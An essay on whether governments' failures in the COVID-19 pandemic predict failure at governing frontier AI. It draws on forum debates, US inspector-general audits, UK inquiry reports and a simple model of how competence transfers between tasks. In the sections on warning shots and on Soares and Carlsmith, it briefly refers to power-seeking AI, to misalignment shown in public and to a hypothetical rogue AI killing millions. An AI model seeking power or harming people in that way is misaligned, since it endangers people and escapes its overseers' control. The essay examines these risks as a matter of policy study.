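# How Pandemic Response Differs from Frontier AI Governance

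## What is the argument from the pandemic to AI?

The argument from the pandemic to AI is a piece of reasoning about governments. It starts from the poor performance of many governments during COVID-19 and concludes that they will probably handle advanced artificial intelligence badly too. Writers worried about catastrophic risk from AI developed it between 2020 and 2022, mostly in essays and comment threads on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.)

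The argument compares two kinds of government work. Pandemic response means how governments tested and vaccinated people, issued guidance, imposed restrictions and bought supplies after COVID-19 appeared. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build. Frontier AI governance covers the laws, rules, licences, export controls and oversight that governments apply to those models and to the chips they need.

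Three of these instruments come up throughout the debate.

- Rulemaking is the legal process by which an agency writes binding rules under a statute. In the United States the agency normally publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and then issues a final rule, which companies can challenge in court.
- Licensing forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. Governments already treat new medicines and nuclear power stations this way, and some proposals would extend the method to the training or release of frontier models.
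- Export control limits the sale or transfer of listed goods, software or technology abroad. In October 2022 the United States began to use it to restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the equipment for making them.

### Warning shots and slow takeoff

In this literature, a warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger to be real. *Preparing for a warning shot* uses a narrower sense for AI: a public display of misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims that its makers did not intend) that falls short of threatening humanity's existence. In a remark that a reader quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the essayist Gwern pointed out that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023, for example, some people were alarmed and others saw a minor, easily patched bug.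 COVID-19 was much harder to dismiss once the hospitals filled, so if governments ignored even that warning, they seem less likely to heed an ambiguous AI incident.

Slow takeoff is a scenario in which AI becomes very powerful over years, leaving time to react. Victoria Krakovna's *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) quotes an economic definition from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At the world economy's normal rate of roughly 3 percent, doubling takes more than twenty years. Even in a slow takeoff, then, institutions would face faster change than any they have known, and in a fast takeoff they would have less than four years to react.

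### How the argument arose

Many people found slow takeoff reassuring because they expected society to learn from weaker AI systems first, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the problem was serious. Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that the pandemic had offered all of these opportunities and that most of the world's institutions had wasted them.

On learning from experience, she compared COVID-19 with SARS, the coronavirus epidemic of 2002 to 2004. Health authorities drew useful lessons from SARS, but those lessons did not cover a disease that people could pass on without symptoms. General AI might also differ from its weaker predecessors in ways that earlier lessons do not cover. On warning signs, she noted that Western countries had at least a month while the epidemic was spreading in China. Most did not use it to stock protective equipment or build up testing,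 although experts had been predicting such an outbreak for years. These were cheap precautions against a tangible danger that experts widely recognised. Risk from general AI is less tangible, and people understand it less well.

Consensus also came late. In March 2020 people were still comparing the virus to flu, so anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before others agreed and risk looking hysterical. Krakovna expected the same with AI, partly because people tend to redefine "real" AI each time a system does something new. If that continues, there might be no consensus until general AI exists.

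Krakovna called all this fairly speculative. She concluded that unless more competent institutions exist by the time general AI arrives, it is not clear that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one. In a later follow-up she stood by the analogy and added examples on both sides. Britain had delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid cancelling Christmas. But governments had generally moved faster against Omicron than against the original virus, which gave her some hope that institutions improve with practice, at least on warnings that resemble earlier ones. In the discussion under the post, she said the pandemic had only slightly changed her view of AI risk, since she had not thought highly of institutions to begin with.

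Nate Soares made a harsher case in 2021, when he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does technical research on making advanced AI safe. In a report completed that April, Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, had estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares (2021) used Carlsmith's own short breakdown of the question and put the chance at 77 percent. The estimates differed partly because the two men expected society to respond differently to an AI accident that stopped short of catastrophe.

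Soares doubted that many such accidents would happen. He thought an AI system able to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage would usually be close to able to kill everyone, leaving little room for a warning. He also doubted that a warning would help. He called COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about biological risk, and bet that governments would neither build permanent systems for making vaccines quickly nor stop gain-of-function research (experiments that give pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily) worldwide. He considered this an easier case than AI, because the research had dubious benefits and only a handful of academics behind it, while AI has large, visible benefits and enormous business interests behind it. If governments could not manage the easier case, he saw little reason to expect them to manage AI.

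Carlsmith's replies, which are included in the published comments, accept part of this. He found the gain-of-function example fairly compelling, but he pointed to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, much smaller disasters than COVID-19, as instructive cases of how societies react to a technology that frightens them. He could also picture a rogue AI killing 50 million people and setting off research bans and intense international coordination. Soares granted that such an event might be enough but predicted that it would not occur, again because the band is too narrow. He was thus making two separate claims, that AI warning shots will be rare and that governments would not respond to one. It is possible to accept either claim without the other, and the pandemic is evidence only about the second.

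Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, recalled advising effective altruists in early 2021 to do all they could to make government sane about biological risk, because this was a practice run for AI. He judged that they had achieved approximately nothing. He considered two replies. One was that AI may need only small and imprecise interventions from government, a view he said he did not really understand. The other was that advisers gain influence with seniority, so people who were junior in 2021 might prevail twenty years later. Soares had some sympathy with that, but he wanted a positive argument that the voices of reason would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

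### The premises

None of these writers set the argument out in numbered steps. A fair reconstruction runs as follows.

1. Governments failed on COVID-19, despite advance warning and obvious stakes.
2. Governing advanced AI is at least as hard.
3. Failure on one predicts failure on the other.
4. Therefore little hope should rest on governments to handle advanced AI well.

Before the claim that governments failed in the pandemic can support a conclusion about AI, it has to specify whether they failed at planning or at reacting. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, an essay of June 2020 (the X stands for "existential"), grants that preparation was dismal. It then collects predictions from February and March of that year, many by people in the same circles as Soares and Krakovna, that turned out too pessimistic about how governments and citizens would react. Behavioural scientists advising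 the British government had been nearly certain that the public would not obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. European lockdowns pushed the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects, down to between 0.6 and 0.8, and an epidemic shrinks whenever that number is below 1. The essay predates the second winter of the pandemic, so it cannot settle how well governments did overall. One reader also objected that staying at home protected the person who stayed, an incentive that other risks may not provide.

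The phrase "at least as hard" has a similar problem, because a task can be harder politically and easier in other respects. Soares meant it politically, because the economic forces in favour of rushing ahead are far larger in AI and the case for expecting catastrophe is murkier and more abstract than the case for expecting another pandemic. Those points have weight, but Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answered Krakovna that a slow takeoff would give decision-makers years to respond, whereas they had weeks with the virus. Carlsmith added that some vices of government could help, since he expected public suspicion of strange new technology to slow AI down whether or not anyone had reasoned well about it.

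### General incompetence or a test of advocates

Two different arguments share these premises, and much of the quarrel over them comes from running the two together.

In the general-incompetence version of the argument, COVID-19 is evidence that governments have low general competence. This version assumes that a government's performance on any task depends largely on a competence shared across all its tasks. Krakovna's appeal to institutional competence is close to this, as is Soares's remark that he and Carlsmith seemed to disagree about the general competence of civilisation. The natural reply is to list things that governments have done well. A critic in the discussion of the 2022 essay cited the preparations for the Y2K computer bug, the American programme that helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War, the tracking of dangerous asteroids, and the forceful reaction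 to the attacks of September 11, 2001.

A commenter defending Soares answered with what amounts to a separate argument, the advocacy-test version. The commenter argued that AI is a harder problem than any that governments have yet solved, including Y2K, asteroids and the nuclear cases, which doesn't require claiming that governments never do anything right. A good outcome through government would therefore require a government to perform better than any has before, and somebody would have to bring that about. COVID-19 was advocates' best chance to show that they could, but they did not even get governments to treat biological risk as sensibly as governments had treated Y2K. The commenter thought there might not be another chance to run a test this close to the AI case.

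The list of past successes does not refute this version, but the version requires a much stronger second premise. AI has to be harder than everything governments have managed before, whereas the general-incompetence version requires only that it be as hard as a pandemic. This version also depends on the advocates having tried in earnest, which other participants in the discussion doubted. One pointed out that nobody in the thread had listed the campaigns or policy papers that made up the supposed effort, and said the pandemic in Britain had left them with the sense that influencing policy was easy and neglected. Soares himself mentioned, as a point for the other side, that effective altruists had worked on pandemic policy for only a few years. The failure of a small, young campaign is weak evidence about what a large, experienced one could do.

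The two versions also rely on different evidence. The general-incompetence version rests mostly on failures in 2020, such as late tests, mask shortages and muddled advice. The advocacy test rests on how governments then handled pandemic prevention, the slow work of limiting risky research and building vaccine capacity before an outbreak. The objection that the pandemic called for fast operations, while AI governance is mostly slow rule-writing, applies to the general-incompetence version. It is much weaker against the advocacy test, because restricting dangerous research also takes slow rule-writing, and Soares's complaint was that nobody could get such a restriction written.

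### What the conclusion was for

The people who made this argument were deciding whether to put their limited money and few trained researchers into policy, technical research or influencing the companies that build frontier AI. The commenter defending Soares argued that work on government might still bring marginal gains, but that a plan is better if it still works when governments behave badly. The commenter thought the best companies deserved more hope because they are closer to the required level of competence than the best governments are. As an alternative to policy, Soares hoped for what he called a pivotal action, in which somebody uses an AI system to prevent any other AI system from destroying humanity. That plan depends almost entirely on solving alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system do what its builders intend, before anyone deploys a system powerful enough to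 be lethal. In a later dialogue, *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, Soares also doubted that humanity would make much use of the extra time if policy did slow AI down.

Christiano (2022) accepted many of the argument's premises but rejected its conclusion. His post, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI whose pessimism resembles that of Soares. Christiano wrote that in 2019 he had been 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to the challenge of a novel problem with very large stakes, and that COVID-19 had lowered his confidence. He agreed that holding back from building powerful AI is a difficult policy problem, which needs international coordination of a kind that has often failed even when the stakes were clearer and the temptations to cheat were weaker.

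Christiano disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to respond. He argued that preferring a pivotal act by an AI developer to ordinary policy influence requires extreme confidence about the details of the policy situation, and he did not think Yudkowsky knew enough about government to justify that confidence. He thought a sufficient change of policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but still far more probable than Yudkowsky considered human survival to be. He added that existing states would see a developer strong enough to carry out a pivotal act as a threat to their existence and would respond strongly. Evidence that governments are bad at hard problems lowers the value of policy work, but it favours the alternatives only if they have better odds, and COVID-19 supplies no evidence that a private company could safely take over the job.

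The most disputed of the three premises is that performance carries over from one task to another. Krakovna, Soares and Christiano all treat failure in public health as evidence that governments will handle AI badly, though they give it different weight. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said the best counterargument he had heard was that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even when the thing it does well is objectively harder. If so, the failures of 2020 could be as bad as the critics say and still be weak evidence of how well an office would review licence applications or decide which chips can be exported.

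## Which tasks did governments fail at in the pandemic?

Testing Kokotajlo's point requires splitting the pandemic response into its separate tasks. Governments had to detect the threat, decide when to act, make and buy supplies, authorise new products, coordinate many separate authorities, and advise the public. Some governments did one of these tasks very badly and another very well within the same year.

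### Four capacities and four kinds of agency

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Public administration scholars Martin Lodge and Kai Wegrich divide it into four parts in *Advancing governance innovation*, a 2014 article in Risk and Regulation.

- Delivery capacity is the ability to make things happen at the front line, such as getting letters to houses or teaching children.
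- Regulatory capacity is the ability to monitor, inspect and enforce.
- Coordination capacity is the ability to bring different bodies together when authority is scattered among them.
- Analytical capacity is the ability to assess developments, interpret information and think ahead.

Lodge and Wegrich argue that every policy area requires all four capacities, though a government can buy some of them from private firms or charities. Still, most of the pandemic tasks depend mainly on one. Detecting the threat is mostly analysis, making and buying supplies is mostly delivery, authorising products is mostly regulation, and aligning ministries, regions and laboratories is coordination. Advising the public takes analysis to establish what is true, then coordination so that agencies give the same answer. Deciding when to act fits the scheme least well, because elected politicians make that decision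 and the four capacities describe the administration that serves them.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) sorts government agencies by whether managers can see the work their staff do and whether they can see its results. In a production agency, such as a tax office, they can see both. In a procedural agency, such as a workplace-safety inspectorate, they can see only the work. The inspectorate can count its inspections but struggles to show how much illness they prevented. In a craft agency, such as an army at war, managers can see only the results. Commanders can't watch their soldiers fight, but they can see whether they took the town. In a coping agency, such as a police force or a school, managers can see little of either.

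The difference matters because an agency that cannot observe its results will usually measure something else. Wilson (1993) argued in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success* that no real measure of a police force's overall success exists, since the murder rate can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the police. Attempts to measure police work therefore tend to rely on response times and arrest rates, which may be unrelated to how safe a city is. Health agencies in 2020 faced the same temptation, since they could count the tests they had shipped or authorised long before they knew how well those tests worked.

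### The CDC's test kits

When a new disease appears, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, normally makes the first test and sends it to public health laboratories. Commercial manufacturers then make tests in larger volumes. In January 2020 the CDC began developing a COVID-19 test from the genome sequence that China had published. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products, authorised the test on 4 February, one day after receiving the complete application. The CDC then made it available to 115 public health and military laboratories.

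Each laboratory had to verify that its kit gave the expected results before using it on patients. By 10 February, ten public health laboratories had reported trouble with one component, and two days later the number had risen to 26. On 21 February only seven public health laboratories were using the test, and no other test was authorised until 29 February.

The Office of Inspector General, an independent auditor inside the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), investigated the failure in *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). The CDC gave the job to a research group with two or three scientists and a yearly budget of $200,000 to $300,000, which was not set up for manufacturing and had no written procedures for it. The CDC's influenza laboratory, which produces a test every year, had manufacturing procedures, but they were specific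 to influenza and to that laboratory. On 15 January the research group's lead scientist asked for about 20 extra people but got about 13, some part-time, and ended up managing every step of the work while also doing part of it. Some staff told the auditors that other parts of the agency had held back people to keep their own teams together.

The group needed reagents, the chemicals that detect the virus, and synthetic viral material to check that the reagents worked. Making both in one laboratory is risky because traces of the viral material can contaminate the reagents and cause false positives. The CDC's core laboratory normally kept the two jobs apart. But outside manufacturers could not supply the viral material for at least two weeks, so the core laboratory agreed under pressure to make both, with precautions. A CDC investigation published in December 2021 concluded that contamination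 had caused false positives and that a possible design flaw had contributed. An FDA official who inspected the laboratories in February 2020 had judged the design sound.

Quality control should have caught the fault, but the scientists were using two incompatible document systems, about four versions of the quality-control procedures were in circulation, and the CDC shipped kits before it had finished checking them. Nobody senior oversaw the technical work, and a laboratory task force only passed progress reports between the scientists and the agency's leaders. KQED's *CDC Report* describes an internal review, obtained by NPR, which found that laboratory officials knew the kit had a high failure rate and sent it out anyway.

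The CDC mainly lacked delivery capacity here. Its scientific analysis was good enough to produce a usable test within two months of the genome's publication, faster than it had produced earlier tests. Once contractors took over manufacturing, they released more than a million tests in the first week of March and more than ten million in the third. The agency also lacked the internal coordination to move trained people to the laboratory that needed them. In Wilson's terms, making test kits was production work. Laboratories can spot a bad kit within days, which is one reason the CDC could repair the failure in weeks. On 26 February the FDA let laboratories drop the faulty component because CDC data confirmed that the test worked without it.

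### The FDA's emergency authorisations

Since 2004, the FDA has been able to authorise an unapproved product in an emergency if the developer gives reason to believe that it may be effective, whereas normal approval requires reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) describes how the agency used this power for tests between January and May 2020.

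In February 2020 the United States had too few COVID-19 tests, and the FDA was slow to find out. It dealt directly with test developers but had little contact with the laboratories using the tests, so it assumed that dozens of them were running the CDC's kit. It learned otherwise from the media. When it asked the CDC on 21 February, the CDC said that seven laboratories were using the kit and assured the FDA that this, with growing capacity at the CDC's own Atlanta site, met the country's needs. Three days later the laboratories' professional association asked the FDA to let some of its members use tests they had developed themselves. Many laboratories had not known that they could apply for authorisation. The gap was a coordination problem, because the FDA lacked information about what was happening in the laboratories. Slow reviewing does not explain it, since the FDA had cleared the CDC's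 test in a day.

The FDA's remedy, which was to loosen its rules, caused a second kind of trouble. From 29 February it let qualified laboratories start testing first and apply within 15 business days, and 245 laboratories had notified it by 11 May that they would do so. On 16 March it went further for antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the disease, and let developers sell them without applying at all, provided they had validated the tests and notified the agency. By the end of April companies had put 164 of these tests on the market. Some performed badly, and some came with false claims that they could diagnose a current infection or that the FDA had approved them. On 4 May the FDA began to require applications from commercial manufacturers, and by November it had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of permitted tests. Its officials later admitted that the March policy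 had been flawed.

The ordinary diagnostic tests had problems too. The FDA analysed 125 applications from laboratories that had developed their own tests and found design or validation faults in 82. A validation fault does not prove that the results were wrong, and HHS Office of Inspector General staff regarded the effect on public health as unclear. The effect was hard to judge partly because laboratories using a test before authorisation did not have to report problems with its performance. The FDA was doing what Wilson called procedural work, since it could count its authorisations (117 by the end of May, compared with 17 in a year during the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic) but could not easily count the patients who got a false result.

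The number of applications made the FDA's work harder. Its microbiology staff normally handle about 100 test applications a year, but they received more than 100 a month for three months in a row. One lead reviewer estimated that 80 percent needed revisions. Because no national testing strategy specified which tests the country needed most, the agency reviewed everything until May, when it began to prioritize home tests and high-volume tests. Developers complained that the requirements kept changing. The FDA revised one application template six times by the end of May, and 65 percent of the 237 developers who answered a survey found it at least somewhat challenging to keep up with the changes, though these respondents may not be typical.

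The FDA had regulatory capacity, including legal powers and staff who could tell a good test from a bad one. It also arranged for the National Cancer Institute's laboratories to evaluate antibody tests independently, which one official believed was the first time the US government had formally tested such products to decide whether to authorise them. But its reviewers ran short of time. Risk and Regulation's *Capacity in regulation*, which adapts Lodge and Wegrich's scheme to regulators, counts the ability to organise regulatory processes as a form of delivery capacity. By that definition, the FDA was short of delivery and coordination capacity. When it suspended its reviews to try to save time, it temporarily gave up the regulatory capacity it had.

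### The changing advice on masks

The public record shows that American officials changed their advice on masks several times, though the inspector general's two reviews do not assess that advice. In February 2020 the CDC did not recommend masks for healthy people. On 29 February the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told the public on Twitter to stop buying them, claiming both that masks would not protect the general public and that health workers needed them. On 3 April the CDC advised people to wear cloth face coverings in public places where it was hard to keep their distance. In May 2021 it told fully vaccinated people that they could go without masks in most settings, and in July, as the Delta variant spread, it asked them to wear masks indoors again in areas with high transmission.

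Officials were trying both to inform the public and to save scarce medical masks for hospitals with that first message. Saving masks was sensible, but a statement about what masks do is a poor way to manage a shortage, and it became an embarrassment when the advice reversed five weeks later. Officials mainly lacked analytical capacity. They did not yet know how often people without symptoms passed on the virus, and the CDC cited growing evidence of such transmission as its reason for the April change. A failure of delivery made things worse, because with enough masks in stock nobody would have had a reason to discourage people from buying them.

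Some of these reversals were justified, because advice should change when the evidence or the virus changes. The July 2021 revision, for example, responded to a variant that spread more easily. The stronger criticism is that officials sounded more certain in February 2020 than their evidence allowed.

In Britain, the problem with public advice was more one of coordination. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* credits the slogan "Stay At Home" with getting people to comply with the first lockdown, but notes that it risked deterring some who needed medical treatment from seeking it. Later, the rules differed between localities and between the four UK nations, and people struggled to work out which applied to them. Governments also blurred the line between advice and law, which in some cases made it practically impossible for the police to enforce the rules.

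### Late decisions in Britain

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its second report in November 2025. The *Module 2 Report* covers the decisions of the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast. In her statement on the report, Hallett summed up their response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month".

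By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated. The UK government issued advisory restrictions on 16 March and imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and cited a modelling estimate that this would have reduced deaths in England by about 23,000 by 1 July. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions. She also thought that restrictions introduced early enough might have shortened the mandatory lockdown or made it unnecessary.

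Ministers acted late in the spring partly because they lacked good information. Britain had little testing and poor surveillance, so they could not see how far the virus had spread, and the health department misleadingly assured them that the country was well prepared. Poor information explains less of what went wrong in the autumn, when governments had far more data. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the scientific advice was high in quality and extremely fast, although the UK government had not given its advisers clear objectives. Even so, England's restrictions were too weak. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions but did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Northern Ireland's divided executive chose a four-week closure, although its advisers had recommended six. Scotland, by contrast, quickly imposed strict local measures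 and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

In this account, the failure that led to the most deaths was only partly one of administrative capacity. A government can have good analysis and still hesitate to impose a visible harm now to prevent a larger one later. That hesitation is not specific to medicine, and it is close to what Krakovna had in mind. But it was not permanent. When the Delta variant appeared in March 2021, all four governments delayed planned relaxations of restrictions so that more people could get vaccinated first.

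### Contact tracing and vaccines

Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person has recently met and asking them to isolate. It depends on testing, and Britain started well because its scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (November 2026) examines what happened next. According to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*, the country had no widespread system of testing, tracing or isolation for several months. In March the government gave up testing and tracing in the community because it did not have enough tests, equipment or capacity to process samples.

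Some of that capacity already existed in public and private laboratories and in local authorities with experience of tracing, but officials did not know what the laboratories could do and failed to work with the local authorities. Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* also reports Hallett's criticism that people asked to isolate got too little financial and practical support, which made them less likely to comply. Ministers then put a great deal of money and effort into a larger system. Hallett judged it "extremely effective" once it was running, but it took months to build while the virus was spreading in days.

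Governments did much better with vaccines. In December 2020 the United Kingdom became the first country to approve a COVID-19 vaccine and begin a vaccination programme. Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds* reports that about 132 million vaccinations were given in 2021, and that about 87 percent of people over 12 had received two doses by June 2022. Rayo's *Covid-19 vaccine rollout a “success story”* reports that Hallett cited a study estimating that the vaccines saved nearly half a million lives in England and Scotland.

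The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* attributes the success to existing research networks, a temporary Vaccine Taskforce, a medicines regulator that worked closely with the industry, and a government willing to fund vaccines before anyone knew whether they would work. When Hallett's findings on vaccines came out in April 2026, Prime Minister Starmer (2026) told Parliament that the universal health service had also made it possible to reach the whole population.

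Buying vaccines and tracing contacts are both largely delivery tasks, and the same government attempted both in the same year. The difference in outcome suggests that a government's ability to deliver varies from task to task. Vaccine procurement needed a fairly small team to sign contracts with companies that already knew how to develop and make medicines. The team could back several candidates and needed only some of them to work, and clinical trials then showed which ones did. Tracing needed laboratories, call centres, local authorities and the cooperation of millions of people, all within weeks. Its managers could count calls but could not directly measure how many infections the calls prevented.

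The United States shows a similar split. Its vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, began in May 2020 and paid for large-scale production while trials were still running. The FDA authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, using the same emergency power it had used for tests. HHS, the parent department of both the CDC and the FDA, helped run the programme.

### What AI governance would need

The three main instruments of frontier AI governance, which are rulemaking, licensing and export control, require a different mix of abilities than pandemic response did. Rulemaking relies on analysis and coordination, because an agency has to understand the technology, weigh public comments and settle disagreements with other departments. Enforcement comes later. Licensing most resembles the FDA's work on tests, and requires regulatory and analytical skill as well as enough staff to process applications.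 Export control requires officials to judge which chips matter, agree on limits with other departments and allied governments, and catch people who evade them.

None of the three instruments requires a government to manufacture anything or run a call centre, so the CDC's contaminated test kits are weak evidence about AI governance. The FDA did not know how many laboratories were testing, and British officials failed to find out what laboratories already existed. These failures are better evidence, because all three instruments depend on knowing what other organisations are doing. Even here, AI governance needs the same kind of capacity but different people to supply it, since an expert on viruses cannot judge a chip. How far performance on one task carries over to another is a statistical question that these cases cannot settle.

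The ratings below are judgements based on the cases above and on what each instrument involves. "Main" marks a capacity that the task mainly depends on. The last column lists the overlaps between the two groups, which are mostly in analysis and coordination.

| Task | Delivery | Regulatory | Coordination | Analytical | Main overlap with the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pandemic response** | | | | | |
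| Detecting the threat | Some | Little | Some | Main | Analysis, with all three instruments |
| Deciding when to act | Little | Little | Main | Main | Analysis and coordination, with rulemaking and export control |
| Making and buying supplies | Main | Little | Some | Some | Slight |
| Authorising products | Some | Main | Some | Main | Nearly complete with licensing |
| Coordinating authorities | Little | Little | Main | Some | Coordination, with rulemaking and export control |
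| Advising the public | Some | Little | Main | Main | Analysis and coordination, with rulemaking |
| **Frontier AI governance** | | | | | |
| Rulemaking | Little | Some | Main | Main | Analysis and coordination, with deciding and advising |
| Licensing | Some | Main | Some | Main | Nearly complete with authorising products |
| Export control | Little | Main | Main | Main | Analysis and coordination, with detecting and coordinating |

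## How far does failure at one task predict failure at another?

Pandemic response and AI governance both depend on analysis and coordination, but we cannot tell from that overlap how much failure at one should lower expectations for the other. In reply to Soares's 2022 essay on warning shots, Kokotajlo argued that a government can do a hard thing well and an easier thing badly. On this view COVID-19 is a single example, and he suggested that this might leave a 10 percent hope of governments behaving sanely about advanced AI. He said he would find the counterargument much more convincing if people could point to problems harder than COVID-19 that governments had handled well.

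### Candidate cases

Kokotajlo offered two possibilities, the Y2K computer bug and the ban on biological weapons. Another participant added the ban on CFCs (gases that damage the ozone layer), the taboo against chemical weapons, and the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. That participant suspected, however, that most of these were easier problems.

Another commenter recalled research by Anders Sandberg, who studies long-term risks, as showing that bans come easily when hardly anyone wants what they forbid. Chemical weapons were not very effective in modern war, manufacturers could replace CFCs with substitutes that worked as well, and few people were eager to clone humans. A commenter's recollection carries little weight as research, but the point is still a serious objection to the list, because a great many people want AI.

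The example of nuclear weapons is harder to dismiss in this way, since many states have had strong reasons to want them. One participant guessed that keeping their spread so slow had been much harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. Another replied that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to discourage proliferation and could put pressure on smaller states that relied on them for protection, but agreed that non-proliferation was probably the harder task. If so, governments failed to ban gain-of-function research after succeeding at something harder, which is enough to support Kokotajlo's point.

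The exchange also shows how hard it is to separate what governments can do from what they want to do. Another commenter said that Bismarck introduced social insurance to weaken the socialists, and that Denmark developed wind power after the oil crises of the 1970s. If motive matters that much, governments may have failed to restrict gain-of-function research because no powerful state cared enough, and an alarming AI accident might motivate Washington and Beijing as nuclear weapons motivated the superpowers. The sceptic replied that AI research is more useful than many of the military technologies that governments have failed to ban, and that it makes money, while those technologies cost money to maintain.

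Examples drawn from memory are a poor sample. One participant suspected that people forget much of the sensible work that large governments do, which would make governments look more uniformly incompetent than they are. A single success at a harder task shows only that competence does not carry over perfectly between tasks, and doesn't establish how much it carries over.

### A simple model

Suppose that governments' scores on each task follow a standard normal distribution, so 0 is average and −1 is one standard deviation below average. Suppose also that scores on any two tasks have a correlation of r, where 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that they always match. If a government scores z on pandemic response, its expected score on AI governance is rz, with a variance of 1 − r².

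If a government's score on each task is the sum of a general competence shared across all tasks and an independent task-specific competence, the correlation r between scores on two tasks is the share of the variance that comes from general competence. At r = 0.3, general competence accounts for 30 percent of the variance between governments on a given task.

A government with a pandemic score of −1.5 is in roughly the bottom 7 percent. If r = 0.3, its expected score on AI governance is −0.45, and it has about a 32 percent chance of doing better than average. If r = 0.7, its expected score is −1.05, and the chance is about 7 percent. Without any pandemic evidence, the chance would be 50 percent.

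However, an average performance may not be enough. If AI governance succeeds only with a score of at least +1, its chance of success is 16 percent before taking the pandemic into account. Taking it into account lowers the chance to 6 percent if r = 0.3 and to 0.2 percent if r = 0.7.

| Score needed for success | No pandemic evidence | Pandemic score −1.5, r = 0.3 | Pandemic score −1.5, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
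| 0 (average) | 50% | 32% | 7% |
| +1 | 16% | 6% | 0.2% |
| +2 | 2.3% | 0.5% | 0.001% |

These numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured either score, and the smallest percentages depend heavily on the assumption of a normal distribution. But the table shows that a guess about difficulty can change the estimate as much as evidence from the pandemic. Raising the required score from 0 to +1 cuts the chance from 50 to 16 percent without any evidence about COVID-19, a bigger drop than the pandemic evidence causes at r = 0.3. The two effects are equal when r is about 0.55. Kokotajlo's tentative 10 percent fits either a weak correlation with a required score of about +0.8 or a correlation of 0.7 with a required score slightly below average, so two people could agree on his number while disagreeing about both the correlation and the required score.

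The example also treats the pandemic as the only evidence about the government. In reality people have decades of evidence about how it runs its tax office, air traffic control and army. Suppose an observer had already seen nine other tasks on which the government scored 0 on average, with every pair of tasks correlated at 0.3. Adding a pandemic score of −1.5 then moves the expected score on AI governance to about −0.12, and the chance of an above-average result is about 44 percent. With a correlation of 0.7 the chance is still about 40 percent, because a higher correlation makes the nine ordinary results more informative as well as the pandemic.

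Under this model, Krakovna was right to change her view only slightly, because she already had a low opinion of institutions. Someone with a high opinion based on a long record shouldn't change their view much either. The pandemic can also count as several scores instead of one. If Britain scored −1.5 on contact tracing and +1.5 on vaccine buying, and both were equally relevant to AI, the two scores would cancel out.

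### Evidence from comparing countries

Political scientists have tried to measure whether states that are good at one thing are good at others. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), Hanson and Sigman combined 21 indicators related to raising taxes, keeping order and running an administration, covering up to 163 countries a year from 1960 to 2015. They assumed that each indicator reflects one or more hidden dimensions of state capacity plus some error, then estimated those dimensions from the data.

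The researchers tried models with one, two and three dimensions, and only the one-dimensional model consistently converged on a stable answer. They concluded that the three kinds of capacity differ in concept but are closely linked in practice. A state needs officials and records to collect taxes, and it needs taxes to pay for officials and soldiers. The result supports the idea of general competence, but it doesn't prove that there is only one dimension, because a model can also fail to converge when the data are too thin or noisy to separate dimensions that do exist.

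The indicators varied widely in how strongly they correlated with the common dimension. The correlation was 0.83 for a World Bank rating of national statistics, 0.81 for a rating of bureaucratic quality, 0.66 for tax revenue as a share of the economy, and 0.59 for how often a country holds a census. It was only 0.03 for police officers per person, possibly because weak states hire more police in response to disorder.

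Those figures are each indicator's correlation with the common dimension, while r is the correlation between two tasks. If the common dimension accounts for everything two indicators share, r is the product of their separate correlations with it, or about 0.67 for statistics and bureaucratic quality and about 0.39 for tax revenue and censuses. Both estimates are probably somewhat high, because several indicators are expert ratings, and an expert who thinks a country is well run may rate it higher on everything. Hanson and Sigman note that the bureaucracy rating may partly reflect analysts' impressions of economic and social outcomes.

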